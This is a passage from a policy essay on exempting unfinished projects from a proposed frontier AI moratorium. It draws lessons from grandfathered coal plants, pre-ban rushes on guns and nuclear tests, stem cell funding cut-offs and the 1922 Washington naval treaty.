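An exemption for unfinished runs may not win much support from AI companies. Huber (2011), who studied American trucking and pesticide rules, found that an industry's make-up and internal competition help determine how much relief existing firms get. The few leading AI developers are rarely at the same stage. A company in the middle of a run would welcome the exemption, but one that had just released a model would do better if its rivals had to stop. Even the exempt company would probably care more about when the moratorium ended than about finishing one run, because its main model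 may lead for only a few months and its investors are paying for growth that depends on later models.

### The lead over rival countries

A moratorium in one country doesn't bind developers in another. If the United States stops its leading runs and China does not, American companies and agencies could end up defending their networks against models better than their own. Finishing its current runs would give the United States a reserve of models, which it could keep in a secure facility even if nobody sold them. Governments would surely ask to let military projects finish too.

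Some supporters of a long moratorium have left room for such an exception. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question the conditions under which one highly secure, closely monitored project to build artificial general intelligence could safely continue during a global halt. It also notes that most frontier development takes place in the United States, so a short American pause could achieve a good deal on its own.

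A saved copy of a half-finished model would give the country part of the same reserve. The run of 10^27 operations described earlier would take a little over nine months on 100,000 chips, so a half-finished one would need about five more. If China needs about a year to catch up, as the AI Futures Project estimates, the United States could wait until about the seventh month before deciding to resume. American officials would have to notice Chinese progress in time and keep the chips available. If the lead is only three months, the restarted run would finish too late, and the argument for letting it finish before pausing would be much stronger. But a finished model would also be more valuable to steal, because a foreign government that stole the half-finished copy would still have to do the other half of the computing itself.

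## Do exempt projects disappear over time? Evidence from old power plants

Exempt projects can last much longer than lawmakers expect. In the 1970s, the United States Congress wrote strict pollution rules for new coal-fired power plants but left most existing ones alone, expecting them to close within a few decades. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) calculates that more than 40 per cent of the coal boilers in use in 1977 were still running in 2018. Lawmakers who exempt existing AI projects may likewise expect the exemption to matter less each year, because models go out of date and chips wear out.

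### Strict rules for new plants

Burning coal gives off sulphur dioxide, a gas that harms people's lungs and causes acid rain. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, large coal boilers could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of it per million British thermal units of heat, but the limit applied only to boilers that owners began building or modifying after 1971. In 1977 Congress also required owners of large new boilers to remove up to 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide that their coal would otherwise have released, which in practice meant installing a smoke scrubber. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that one common type cost $25 million to $150 million for a 100-megawatt boiler, plus up to $2 million a year to run.

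The 1977 amendments also established New Source Review, which requires owners to get a permit before building a large source of pollution or modifying an old one. The requirements depend on the local air, according to the National Academies' *Regulatory Overview*. Where the air meets national standards, the owner must use the best pollution controls available. Where it doesn't, the owner must match the lowest emission rate that any similar plant has achieved, and must usually also secure cuts from other polluters to offset the new emissions. Getting a permit takes money and time, with the process averaging 496 days for a new coal boiler between 2002 and 2014.

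Owners of existing plants could ignore all of this unless they modified the plants. They still had to obey state sulphur limits, which were generally looser.

According to Hsu (2006), Congress exempted the old plants because it wanted to respect their owners' expectations and because controls are cheaper to build into a new plant. Members of Congress also thought the problem would soon go away. Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee expected most of the 200 coal plants that were then more than 20 years old to be "phased out of operation in the next 5 to 20 years".

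He had good reason for this. Engineers in the 1970s designed coal plants to last 30 to 40 years, according to *Clean Air*, a 2003 report by the Congressional Research Service. As a plant aged, it burned more fuel for the same electricity and broke down more often, until its owner replaced it or kept it only for emergencies. But owners did this when building a new plant was cheaper than running the old one, and the new law changed that.

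### Why owners kept the old plants

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an old plant produces electricity for $44 per megawatt-hour and a new one could produce it for $42, including construction. Pollution controls would add $12 per megawatt-hour at the old plant and $5 at the new one.

| Rule | Old plant, $ per MWh | New plant, $ per MWh | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls required | 44 | 42 | New |
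| Controls at every plant | 56 | 47 | New |
| Controls at new plants only | 44 | 47 | Old |

The owner saves $2 by replacing the old plant if there is no rule, and $9 if every plant needs controls. The owner keeps the old plant only if the rule exempts it. Pollution could then be higher than if Congress had done nothing, because even a new plant without controls would probably have burned less coal for the same electricity.

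The $3 advantage also gives the owner money for repairs, so the plant's age is a poor guide to when it will close. If the old plant produces 3 million megawatt-hours a year, the owner can spend almost $9 million a year replacing worn-out parts before a new plant becomes the better choice.

Owners of real plants behaved much like this. By the early 1980s, engineers could refurbish a coal plant well enough to preserve its efficiency, and this cost less than building a new plant with all the required controls. Between 1989 and 2000, American utilities retired only 2,295 of about 300,000 megawatts of coal capacity, or less than 1 per cent. They also ran their coal plants harder, raising output from 59 per cent of the maximum possible in 1989 to 71 per cent in 2000, while the fuel needed for each unit of electricity hardly changed. The Congressional Research Service would have expected ageing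 plants to become less efficient and less reliable under the old maintenance practices.

A moratorium on new frontier models would protect an exempt model's lead. AI models seem to age much faster than boilers, but models such as GPT-5 lose their lead because rivals can train better ones, which a moratorium would forbid. The Clean Air Act, by contrast, only made new plants more expensive. Unlike a power plant, a single exempt training run eventually finishes, so lawmakers should worry more about what the company may do with the model afterwards. An exempt data centre is more like an old boiler, because its owner can keep the building and replace the chips.

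### How much could an owner repair?

Under the law, an old plant lost its exemption and had to meet the rules for new plants if its owner modified it. Congress defined a modification as "any physical change" or change in operation that increased emissions. If EPA had applied that definition strictly, most owners who rebuilt their plants would have needed scrubbers.

But in 1975 EPA had excluded maintenance, repair and replacement that it considered routine for the type of plant. Some exclusion was sensible, since owners would otherwise have needed a permit every time they replaced a pump. Utilities responded by spreading large refurbishments over many maintenance periods, so that each piece of work looked routine. In the trade literature, engineers stopped writing about "life extension" and began writing about "asset management" and "unit integrity". The exclusion also came to cover more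 work as more owners used it, because work that nearly every utility does is, in one sense, routine.

Old plants could keep their exemption even more easily under another EPA test, which counted a plant as new if its owner spent more than half the price of a new plant on replacement components. Most refurbishments cost far less than that, and the Congressional Research Service found no case in EPA's database in which the agency had applied this test to a power plant.

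The first big dispute concerned the Wisconsin Electric Power Company (WEPCO) and its Port Washington plant. The plant's five coal units had started up between 1935 and 1960. All had deteriorated, and the company had shut one down because it might fail catastrophically. WEPCO wanted to replace major components, including steam drums and air heaters, and run the plant until 2010 instead of retiring it in 1992. It argued that replacing old parts with similar new ones was not a physical change and was in any case routine. EPA disagreed in 1988 and could find no renovation at any other power plant that came close to this one in size.

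A federal appeals court agreed in 1990 that the work was a physical change and not routine, but it rejected how EPA had calculated the increase in emissions. EPA had compared the plant's actual emissions before the work with what it could emit afterwards at full capacity. The judges thought this unreasonable for a plant with a long operating record, so the project did not count as a modification under New Source Review. Three of the units still had to meet the separate emission standards that dated from 1970.

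In 1992, EPA began letting utilities compare a power plant's past emissions with their own projection of its future emissions. A utility could leave out any increase caused by higher demand for electricity if the plant could already have met that demand. It had to document the plant's emissions for five years afterwards. The company that wanted the exemption therefore made the forecast that decided whether its plant stayed exempt. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it had to predict how much an update would improve its exempt model.

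### Lawsuits and a more generous rule

In November 1999 the Clinton administration sued several large utilities for modifying old plants without permits. The utilities replied that the industry had always done such work. The Tennessee Valley Authority calculated that it would have lost 32 per cent of its coal capacity if it had capped its emissions under a narrow reading of the exemption for "routine" repairs, and FirstEnergy calculated a loss of 39 per cent. The figures support the utilities' argument that the repairs were necessary, but they also show how much capacity depended on the exemption.

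By March 2005, nine companies had settled with EPA and agreed to spend about $5.3 billion on controls that would cut sulphur dioxide emissions by roughly 655,000 tons a year. They also paid $35 million in penalties, less than 1 per cent of that sum. A company that had put off buying scrubbers for ten or fifteen years had probably saved far more than its penalty. The full reductions were not due until 2010 to 2015, more than three decades after Congress created the exemption.

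President George W. Bush's administration defended the lawsuits but also tried to make the routine-maintenance exclusion much wider. Its 2003 rule would have let an owner replace components with equivalent ones without a permit if each replacement cost no more than 20 per cent of the value of the whole unit, the unit's basic design stayed the same, and the unit met its existing emission limits. The owner of a $500 million unit could have spent up to $100 million on each replacement. On its face, the rule would have let an owner rebuild most of a unit through a series of replacements.

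The rule never took effect. Several states and environmental groups challenged it, and the D.C. Circuit suspended it in December 2003. The court struck it down in *State of New York v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) because Congress had written "any physical change" into the law in 1970, and EPA could not ignore the word "any". The court also found it odd that a law meant to limit pollution increases would let plants emit significantly more without review.

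By the late 1980s, some old plants owned by Duke Energy, a utility in the Carolinas, had deteriorated so far that they were often or always out of service. Normally the owner would have scrapped them. Instead, Duke replaced or redesigned boiler parts between 1988 and 2000, at several times the original cost of the entire generating unit, according to Bialek and colleagues. Inflation presumably explains some of the difference, but Duke still spent a lot of money on plants that Congress had expected to close.

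The legal dispute was about how to measure an increase in pollution. Suppose a boiler emits 2,000 pounds of sulphur dioxide an hour and breaks down so often that it runs for only 4,000 hours a year. If a refurbishment lets it run for 6,000 hours at the same hourly rate, its annual emissions rise by half. A lower court had held that EPA must use the same test for New Source Review as for the older emission standards, which counted emissions by the hour. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy Corporation* (2007), which left EPA free to count annual emissions. Lawyers were still litigating which changes to a plant ended its exemption thirty years after the 1977 law.

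### How much the exemption delayed retirement

Old plants might have stayed open without any exemption, because engineers had learned how to repair them and their owners had already paid for most of the construction. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2022 working paper, tries to separate the exemption's effect from these other causes by comparing exempt coal boilers with boilers subject to New Source Review. The working paper uses data on 1,238 boilers between 1985 and 2017, of which 542 retired, and adjusts for each boiler's age and size, state sulphur rules, the price of pollution permits and conditions in each year.

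They found that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 per cent. It also added about 1,150 hours of operation a year. The two retirement figures imply that about 4 per cent of boilers would have retired each year without the exemption, and about 1.6 per cent did with it. If those chances had stayed constant from 1977 to 2018, the share still running would be

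- without the exemption: 0.96^41 ≈ 19 per cent
- with the exemption: 0.984^41 ≈ 52 per cent.

The actual share was somewhat over 40 per cent. This is only a rough check, because retirement chances change as boilers age, but it suggests that the exemption may have more than doubled the number of surviving boilers.

Exempt boilers are by definition older than the others, and no statistical adjustment can fully correct for that. The researchers think this makes their estimate of the delay too low, because newer boilers were more efficient and should have lasted longer. Their estimate of the harm is less certain. In 2025 they put the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year, while the 2022 draft had put it at up to $65 billion for 1998 alone.

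An older study by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) examined 44 privately owned utilities between 1969 and 1983. It found that regulation had made their equipment 3.29 years older on average, an increase of about 25 per cent, but that the greater age had no statistically significant effect on emissions. It also estimated that emissions would have been about 35 per cent higher without regulation. The law therefore did a good deal of good despite its large exemption, which is a serious reason not to reject a moratorium just because it exempts some projects.

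The dates probably explain much of the disagreement. The data in Nelson's study end in 1983, just as utilities were learning to refurbish plants and before most of the plants would have reached retirement. An exemption that only delays retirement does little harm in its first ten years, when most of the exempt plants would have been running anyway. Nelson's result may therefore be more relevant to a two-year pause, and the longer record to a pause without an end date.

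Bialek and colleagues also review studies that used other methods. Heutel (2011) modelled how owners choose between scrapping, cleaning up and investing in a plant. In the model, the exemption from the 1970 standards increased both the survival of old boilers and their emissions, but this result depends on how well the model describes real owners. Coysh and colleagues (2020) compared countries and found that power plants retired significantly later where the rules differed more between old and new plants. Those countries may differ in other ways too, so the finding supports the American evidence but does not prove that the rules delayed retirement. Levinson (1999), however, found that such rules had no significant effect on the age of commercial printing and paint factories, possibly because complying cost those factories much less than a scrubber costs a power plant.

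Old plants were clearly dirtier, whether or not the exemption kept them open longer. Varadarajan (2003), in *Billboards and Big Utilities*, attributes about two-thirds of US sulphur dioxide emissions and a third of nitrogen oxide emissions to old sources under looser rules, particularly coal plants. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, compared older and newer units in 2012, and Bialek and colleagues cite its work as evidence that the two groups' emission rates differed widely.

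Enforcing the modification rule had mixed effects. Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007), in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, found that plants cut their emissions when they became likely targets of a lawsuit over New Source Review. But an owner can also avoid a lawsuit by not improving the plant. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, found evidence that stricter enforcement led owners to avoid spending that might count as a modification. An earlier draft, *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram 2006), found no clear effect on fuel efficiency, so the lost investment may not have done much damage. An AI company might similarly put off a safety improvement for fear of losing its exemption.

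### Who was to blame

Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler gave an early political explanation in their 1981 book *Clean Coal/Dirty Air*. They argued that environmentalists had joined forces with producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States. The producers wanted a rule that required scrubbers because they would have lost customers if utilities could meet the standard by switching to low-sulphur western coal. Ackerman and Hassler also warned that expensive scrubbers at new plants would give utilities a reason to keep their old plants running.

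In their book *Struggling for Air*, Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke blame the exemption. According to Oren's *Struggling for Context* (2016), they argue that a "tragic flaw" in the 1970 law encouraged older units to keep running. *Grandfathering Coal* (2016), a summary of a panel discussion about the book, says they also think the exemption discouraged utilities from updating their existing plants.

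These explanations are compatible, because an owner's choice depends only on the difference in cost between the two plants. In the example above, the new plant costs $47 and the exempt old one $44. If low-sulphur coal had let new plants comply for $1 instead of $5, the new plant would have cost $43 and the owner would have chosen it. Making the old plant install controls would also have led the owner to choose the new one. A moratorium has no equivalent of the cheaper standard, because a company can't comply with a ban on training new frontier models by training one more cheaply.

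Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, accept that the Bush administration's wider exclusion would have encouraged some useful modernisation, but argue that it would have discouraged other modernisation that was just as desirable. They do not reject every exemption, but conclude that those without significant limits create bad incentives and cannot be justified as fair to owners. Revesz also co-wrote the 2025 study of boiler retirements, so several of the most critical accounts come from the same small group of scholars. But the Congressional Research Service had no stake in the argument, and the retirement figures in its report also support their criticism.

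### Getting round the exemption

Congress could have ended the exemption directly. In October 1998 Senator Patrick Leahy introduced a bill that would have required existing plants to meet New Source Review within ten years, and Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced another to bring them under the same rules. According to *Billboards and Big Utilities*, Congress enacted neither. By then the exemption was more than twenty years old, and utilities had made large investments that relied on it.

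Congress had already found a way around this problem for sulphur dioxide. The 1990 amendments capped power plants' total emissions at about 9 million tons a year, with the first cuts due in 1995. EPA gave existing plants tradable allowances, each covering one ton. Any plant that emitted more than its allowances covered had to buy more, no matter when it was built.

The old plant in the example produces 3 million megawatt-hours a year. If it emits 20 pounds of sulphur dioxide for each, it emits 30,000 tons a year. The law based a plant's allowances on the fuel it had burned between 1985 and 1987:

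allowances (tons) = 1.2 pounds × average heat input in million British thermal units ÷ 2,000.

A plant of this size might use 30 million such units of heat a year and receive 18,000 allowances. Its owner would have to buy 12,000 more, switch to cleaner coal or install a scrubber.

The cap also reduced the advantage of staying open. Suppose a new plant with a scrubber emits 2 pounds per megawatt-hour, 18 pounds less than the old one. The old plant's $3 advantage would disappear once allowances cost more than about $333 a ton. Real prices ranged from 1 cent to $860 a ton, so the cap would have favoured replacement in some years but not others.

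Under the cap, owners who closed a plant kept receiving its free allowances and could sell them. Owners who closed an old plant under New Source Review lost a valuable privilege, so they had a reason to keep it open. The cap also favoured existing owners, since new plants received no free allowances, but those owners didn't have to keep burning coal to benefit.

The Congressional Research Service found that the cap reduced sulphur dioxide from coal plants more in 1995 alone than New Source Review had in about twenty years. Nearly every plant complied with the cap, while hardly any existing coal plants had complied with New Source Review, if EPA's lawsuits were right.

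The cap required smaller cuts than fully ending the exemption would have. In one government forecast, applying New Source Review to all but the smallest coal plants would have cut their sulphur dioxide emissions to 1.94 million tons in 2010, compared with 9.7 million if EPA stopped enforcing the programme. The two programmes also interfered with each other. If EPA made one plant install a scrubber, its owner could sell the spare allowances to another plant, which could then pollute more. EPA therefore required utilities that settled its lawsuits to surrender allowances.

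An AI law could borrow the idea by limiting each company's total computing and counting exempt training runs towards the limit. A company that continued an exempt run would then have less computing left for other work. But a ton of sulphur dioxide from one plant does roughly the same harm as a ton from its neighbour, whereas two models trained with the same amount of computing may not be equally dangerous. A company could stay well within its limit and still produce the model that lawmakers most wanted to prevent.

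In 2001 the Texas legislature instead gave owners of industrial plants that predated the state's own permit rules several years to get a permit or shut down. Owners had time to plan, but they could not keep the exemption by repairing their equipment. Leahy's bill would have done something similar nationwide.

### New exemptions since 2025

Old plants have recently gained further relief, some of it from rules that had covered them. In March 2025 President Donald Trump's administration invited coal plants, chemical factories and other facilities to apply by email, by the end of the month, for exemptions from parts of the Clean Air Act. By May 2026 it had granted two-year exemptions to more than 180 facilities in 38 states and Puerto Rico and was considering more, according to *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation’s Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026). The EPA told Olalde that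 its air quality experts had played no meaningful part in deciding which facilities qualified. The administration granted these exemptions case by case, so a plant did not have to be old to get one, and they have an expiry date, unlike the 1977 exemption.

On 14 September 2026 EPA also repealed most of its 2024 limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. The limits had applied to existing coal plants, including those that underwent a large modification. EPA (2026) argued in its fact sheet that the technology was not available at the scale and pace required, and estimated savings of up to $310 billion. Blum (2026), in *Trump’s ‘largest deregulatory action ever’ in the power sector*, reports that the change will keep old coal plants open longer and help supply electricity for the AI boom. A moratorium on new data centres would remove part of that demand, unless it exempted those already half-built.

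The federal government has allowed old plants to stay open and has even ordered some to keep running that their owners had planned to retire. *The Cost of Federal Mandates to Retain Fossil-Burning Power Plants*, published in August 2025 by the environmental law group Earthjustice, examines these orders. EPA defended the 2026 repeal of the carbon limits partly by arguing that the limits would have caused "premature retirement of many power plants". A coal boiler that was already running when Congress wrote the 1977 exemption would have been at least 49 years old by then.

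## Do developers rush to qualify before the cut-off date?

Announcing a cut-off date can speed up the work a pause is meant to stop, because developers can start new projects in time to qualify for an exemption. Past cases suggest that many would. American gun makers more than doubled their output of assault weapons in the year Congress banned them. The United States carried out more nuclear tests in the seven weeks before a 1958 moratorium than in all of 1957.

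### The incentive to start early

Suppose a company plans to begin a training run in June, and Congress is debating a moratorium that would exempt runs begun before 1 April. Starting in March would cost an extra $100 million, because the company would have to use older chips and a training method it hasn't finished testing. If the moratorium passes, having an exempt run will be worth $400 million. Starting early pays when

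chance that the moratorium passes × value of an exempt run > extra cost of starting early.

In this invented case, the company should rush if it thinks the bill has more than a 25 per cent chance of passing. But it may be able to qualify much more cheaply by training for an afternoon, saving a copy of the model and saying that the run has begun. If that costs $1 million, it is worth doing when the chance is above 0.25 per cent, which might be true even of a bill that almost nobody expects to pass.

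Competition adds to the pressure. A company that would happily wait until June may still start in March if it expects its rivals to, since otherwise it could be the only one left idle.

### Two American gun bans

The best measurements of such a rush come from the US federal assault weapons ban of 1994. Congress prohibited the manufacture and sale of certain semiautomatic guns with military features, and of most magazines holding more than ten rounds, but exempted those made before 13 September 1994. During the debate, dealers and collectors speculated that exempt guns would become valuable, and prices rose by 50 per cent or more. *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban* (Roth and Koper, 1999) estimates that output of five leading types, including legal substitutes, rose from an average of 91,000 a year between 1989 and 1993 to about 204,000 in 1994. Output of two brands of cheap pistol that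 the law did not ban fell from 283,000 a year to 184,000 over the same period, so a general boom in gun sales is unlikely to explain the rise.

A later evaluation, *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), supports this for rifles. Output of the banned type of rifle rose by 81 per cent between 1990–91 and 1993–94, while output of comparable rifles rose by 15 per cent. The evidence on pistols is weaker, because output of assault pistols rose by 69 per cent but output of all handguns also rose, by 47 per cent. Koper, Woods and Roth warn that their figures are largely descriptive and that readers should be cautious about causes.

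Many of the people who rushed lost money. Manufacturers had made so many exempt guns that prices fell within months. The price of AR-15 rifles, which had at least doubled, returned to about its 1992 level. Legal substitutes also came on the market, since shortening a barrel by a few millimetres could make a banned gun legal. Developers might likewise rush for an exemption that turns out to be worth little, but the extra models would still exist.

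The rush made only a modest difference to the number of exempt guns. Output in 1994 was about 113,000 above the earlier average, less than a tenth of the at least 1.5 million assault weapons Americans already owned. There were also about 25 million exempt magazines, and importers brought in another 4.7 million between 1995 and 2000. Criminal use of guns with large magazines held steady or rose until at least the late 1990s, which Koper and colleagues attribute mainly to the exempt stock. Even if lawmakers prevented every rushed AI project, they would still have to deal with everything that existed beforehand. But a few rushed training runs could matter more than the extra guns did, because the newest models are likely to be the most capable.

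Buyers can start rushing to buy before anyone has written a bill. After a gunman killed five children at a California school in January 1989, politicians called for a ban on semiautomatic rifles. Calls to one shop about such guns soon rose from about one a week to about 100, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Calls to Ban Assault Weapons Spur Sales of Guns in County*.

The 1986 ban on new machine guns gave manufacturers much less warning. A congressman added it to a wider gun bill just before the House voted, as Michigan Public's *The Decades-Old Gun Ban That's Still on the Books* (2013) recounts. *FOPA 1986 Explained*, from the pro-gun site We Like Shooting, gives the date as 10 April. President Ronald Reagan signed the bill on 19 May and the ban took effect that day, so manufacturers had 39 days' warning.

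Manufacturers seem to have used the weeks before the 1986 ban to make and register more machine guns. Iannamico, who writes for the magazine *Small Arms Review*, says that those who knew of the deadline worked overtime to do so. In July, staff at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) were also working overtime to clear a large backlog of applications, most of them for machine guns, according to *An Open Letter to Licensees and Others Concerned* (Higgins, 1986). *More Gun Dealers Than Gas Stations* (Violence Policy Center, 1992) also describes an industry that "worked feverishly", but it places the rush between the signing and the start of the ban, which took effect on signing. These accounts are good testimony that there was a rush, but none gives a count of the guns made in those weeks.

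Some manufacturers also registered large numbers of loose parts before the cut-off. Regulators had decided that certain small parts, which turn an ordinary rifle into an automatic one, counted as machine guns by themselves and were illegal unless registered. Each part registered in time therefore became an exempt machine gun in law. Shops had once sold one such part for as little as $29. By 2017 a registered one cost about as much as an exempt M16 rifle, whose price Iannamico compares to that of a new car.

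Brown estimates in *182,619* that there were about 250,000 exempt machine guns in May 1986. An ATF audit found 182,619 in November 2007, roughly a quarter fewer. Shea, a machine-gun dealer, describes a group that got around the ban on making new ones by moving serial numbers from cheap exempt guns onto newly made receivers, the part that legally counts as the gun. An AI company could do something similar by giving a new model the name of an exempt one.

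The number of licensed machine-gun dealers rose from 2,696 in 1985 to 5,427 in 1987, but probably not because people were rushing to beat the cut-off date. The Violence Policy Center thinks that many collectors took out licences because dealers could obtain guns with fewer checks and keep new ones as sales samples. By 1990 the number of dealers had fallen to about 2,800.

### A deadline with monthly figures

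A paperwork change thirty years later shows the timing of a rush more clearly. In January 2016, ATF published a rule requiring fingerprints and photographs from the people behind any trust or company that applied for a machine gun, silencer or similar weapon. The rule covered applications made from 13 July, so buyers had six months' notice in which to apply without the extra checks.

ATF's *Appendix LRP* (2022) gives the number of applications received each month. It averaged about 13,700 between May and November 2015, then climbed to 24,482 in January 2016 and 78,614 in July, before falling to 6,346 in August.

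From January to July, ATF received about 176,000 more applications than the earlier average implies, or nearly thirteen months' worth at that average. Over the next seven months, it received about 36,000 fewer than the average implies, which offset only about a fifth of the surge. Some of the other buyers may have applied years early, and some might never have applied without a deadline. Other events could have raised demand in 2016, but they would not explain a fall of more than 90 per cent in a single month.

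### Nuclear tests and stem cells

On 22 August 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons for a year from 31 October, when talks with the Soviet Union and Britain were due to begin. The United States conducted 37 tests in Nevada between 12 September and 30 October, more than the 32 it had conducted in all of 1957. The three countries together conducted 116 tests in 1958, up from 55 in 1957, and none in 1959.

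The yearly total overstates the rush because it includes a long Pacific series that the United States had planned before Eisenhower's announcement. Many of the Nevada tests were small safety experiments, and some would have taken place anyway. But without the deadline, it is hard to explain why the United States held so many in the last seven weeks. The Soviet Union also tested heavily that October, and it tested two more weapons in the first days of November, after the talks had opened.

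The Soviet Union ended the moratorium in September 1961, and the three countries made 177 tests in 1962. That figure is better evidence of how hard countries may work to catch up after a pause collapses than of a rush to beat a ban, because nobody knew then that a treaty was a year away. In July 1963 the three agreed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. None of them tested in the atmosphere during the eleven weeks before it entered into force on 10 October 1963. They could continue testing underground, so more atmospheric tests would have gained them little and might have lost them the treaty.

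President George W. Bush gave scientists no time to rush when he limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. In a televised speech at 9 p.m. on 9 August 2001, he said the government would fund this research only if the cells came from existing lines, which are populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory. The cut-off was the time of the speech, so a scientist who heard it was already too late to create a new line that qualified. People had expected a decision for months, but they could not know that it would depend on a date.

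The immediate cut-off did not prevent exaggerated claims about how many stem cell lines existed. Bush said there were more than 60, and the National Institutes of Health later listed 78 as eligible. Only about 21 ever became available to researchers. A line could qualify if a laboratory had begun deriving it before the speech, so the list included frozen cells that nobody had yet grown into a stable line. The AI equivalent would be counting every saved copy of an abandoned training run as an existing project.

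The table compares the warning that people had with what they did.

| Cut-off | Warning | Usual activity | Activity before the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault weapons, 1994 | More than a year of debate | 91,000 guns a year | 204,000 in 1994 |
| Weapon applications, 2016 | 6 months | 13,700 a month | 78,614 in the last month |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | 11 weeks | Many in 1962 | None |
| US nuclear tests, 1958 | 10 weeks | 32 in 1957 | 37 in 7 weeks |
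| Machine guns, 1986 | 39 days | Not counted | Overtime and a backlog |
| Stem cell lines, 2001 | None | Not counted | No time to respond |

The length of the warning matters mainly relative to the time needed to qualify. A manufacturer can make a gun in days and a buyer can fill in a form in an evening, so a few weeks' warning is enough for either. Nobody can build a power plant in 39 days, though an owner might start construction. People also need a reason to hurry, which the nuclear powers mostly lacked in 1963.

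### The battleship that Japan would not give up

The Washington naval conference of 1921–22 shows how one disputed claim that a project is finished can produce several more. When it opened on 12 November 1921, U.S. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the great naval powers scrap all the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) they were building and build no more for ten years. The United States, Britain and Japan would each keep one recently completed ship.

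Japan's ship would have been the *Nagato*, but its delegates also wanted to keep her sister ship, the *Mutsu*, which the Americans had listed for scrapping. They insisted that she was already finished. Accounts still differ about how complete she was. Navy General Board, a naval history site, counts her as under construction when the conference began, while Old Tokyo calls her "nearing completion". Old Tokyo also notes that she had a special place in many Japanese hearts. By 30 November the dispute had deadlocked the talks.

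Hughes, Arthur Balfour of Britain and Admiral Kato Tomosaburo of Japan met privately in mid-December. Hughes told the others that if Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the United States and Britain would "have to build", and he wanted to finish two American battleships. Balfour objected that Britain had nothing comparable, because even its newest ship, the *Hood*, had been designed before the battle of Jutland in 1916. He asked for two very large new ships. Hughes would accept only smaller ones, and after two more days they settled on a limit of 35,000 tons each.

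The final treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), let Japan keep the *Mutsu*, the United States finish two ships and Britain build two new ones. The three countries ended up with eight of the newest capital ships, instead of the three that Hughes's opening plan would have left them.

The amount of work already done on a ship was a poor guide to whether she survived. The *Mutsu* was complete or nearly so, and Japan had a reasonable case for keeping her. But once her exemption threatened the balance between the navies, Britain and the United States wanted something of equal value, whether or not they had ships nearly finished. Britain's new ships did not yet exist. The American battleship *Washington* was almost 76 per cent complete when work stopped in February 1922, but the navy sank her as a target in 1924, according to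 Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington (BB-47), construction canceled 1922*.

Britain also prepared a claim by ordering four huge battlecruisers a few weeks before the conference. According to Navy General Board, historians agree that it did so purely to have something to bargain with. The Treasury had no intention of paying for them. At the conference, Britain received credit for scrapping the four ships, which were still mostly plans.

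The negotiators did require countries to scrap older battleships once their extra ones were finished. The United States had to scrap two and Britain four, which reduced Britain's permitted fleet from 580,450 tons to 558,950. A moratorium could similarly require a company that finished one training run to give up another. The treaty also let each country convert two condemned hulls into aircraft carriers, "to effect economy". The United States and Japan both did, and carriers mattered more than battleships in World War II.

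### What rushing would look like in AI

No government has imposed an AI moratorium with a cut-off date, so there is no direct evidence of how developers would respond. There is weak evidence that they don't always rush. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off for the extra time that the European Union's AI Act gives existing models to comply. But the company may have cared little about delaying paperwork, and would surely care more about whether it could train its next model at all.

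Developers could act in time. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example need about three days to perform 10^25 operations, the lower of the two thresholds in bills before Congress. In 39 days, the warning that gun makers had in 1986, they could complete a run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations. A company with enough spare chips could start and finish a very large run between a vote in the House and the president's signature. Data centres take longer to build. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites about four months for the fastest frontier data centre completed so far, and twelve months for the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one, which would draw roughly the output of a large power station.

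An early start might also make a training run less safe, because engineers who had planned to begin in June would have less time to test their methods and prepare ways to monitor the model. This is an inference from the work the company would have to skip.

Nominal runs are a bigger worry because they cost little. A developer could start fifty training runs, spend a few hours on each and save the results. After the cut-off, it could continue whichever one suited its plans. Gun makers did much the same when they registered loose parts, and so did Britain when it ordered ships it didn't mean to build. Requiring a minimum amount of completed computing would make such claims more expensive, but if the minimum were low, a developer might only have to train each model for a few days.

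A company can also stockpile for later by buying chips, paying experts to write and grade answers, and having its current models generate training text. It could use all of this in an exempt run or keep it until the moratorium ends.

Setting the cut-off at the moment of announcement would stop developers who had waited for the news from qualifying through early starts or nominal runs. It would not prevent stockpiling, which needs no exemption and would remain legal unless the moratorium covered it separately. It would also exempt projects that companies had already begun as a precaution. As the stem cell list shows, officials would still have to check whether claimed projects were real.

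A president can sometimes announce a rule and apply it the same evening, but Congress has to debate a bill in public. Sanders and Casar announced theirs on 3 September 2026, and a law that exempted projects under way on the day it passed would give companies months to start new ones. Lawmakers could instead set the cut-off at the day they announced the bill. A company that started a training run after that day would get no exemption and would risk having to stop partway through. The rule would need careful wording, and companies would still have some reason to start early if they thought they could lobby successfully for a later date.

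An approaching expiry date could set off another rush. Finke points out that developers confident that an international agreement would lapse could spend its last months preparing for a burst of development.

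## Do case-by-case exemptions shrink or grow?

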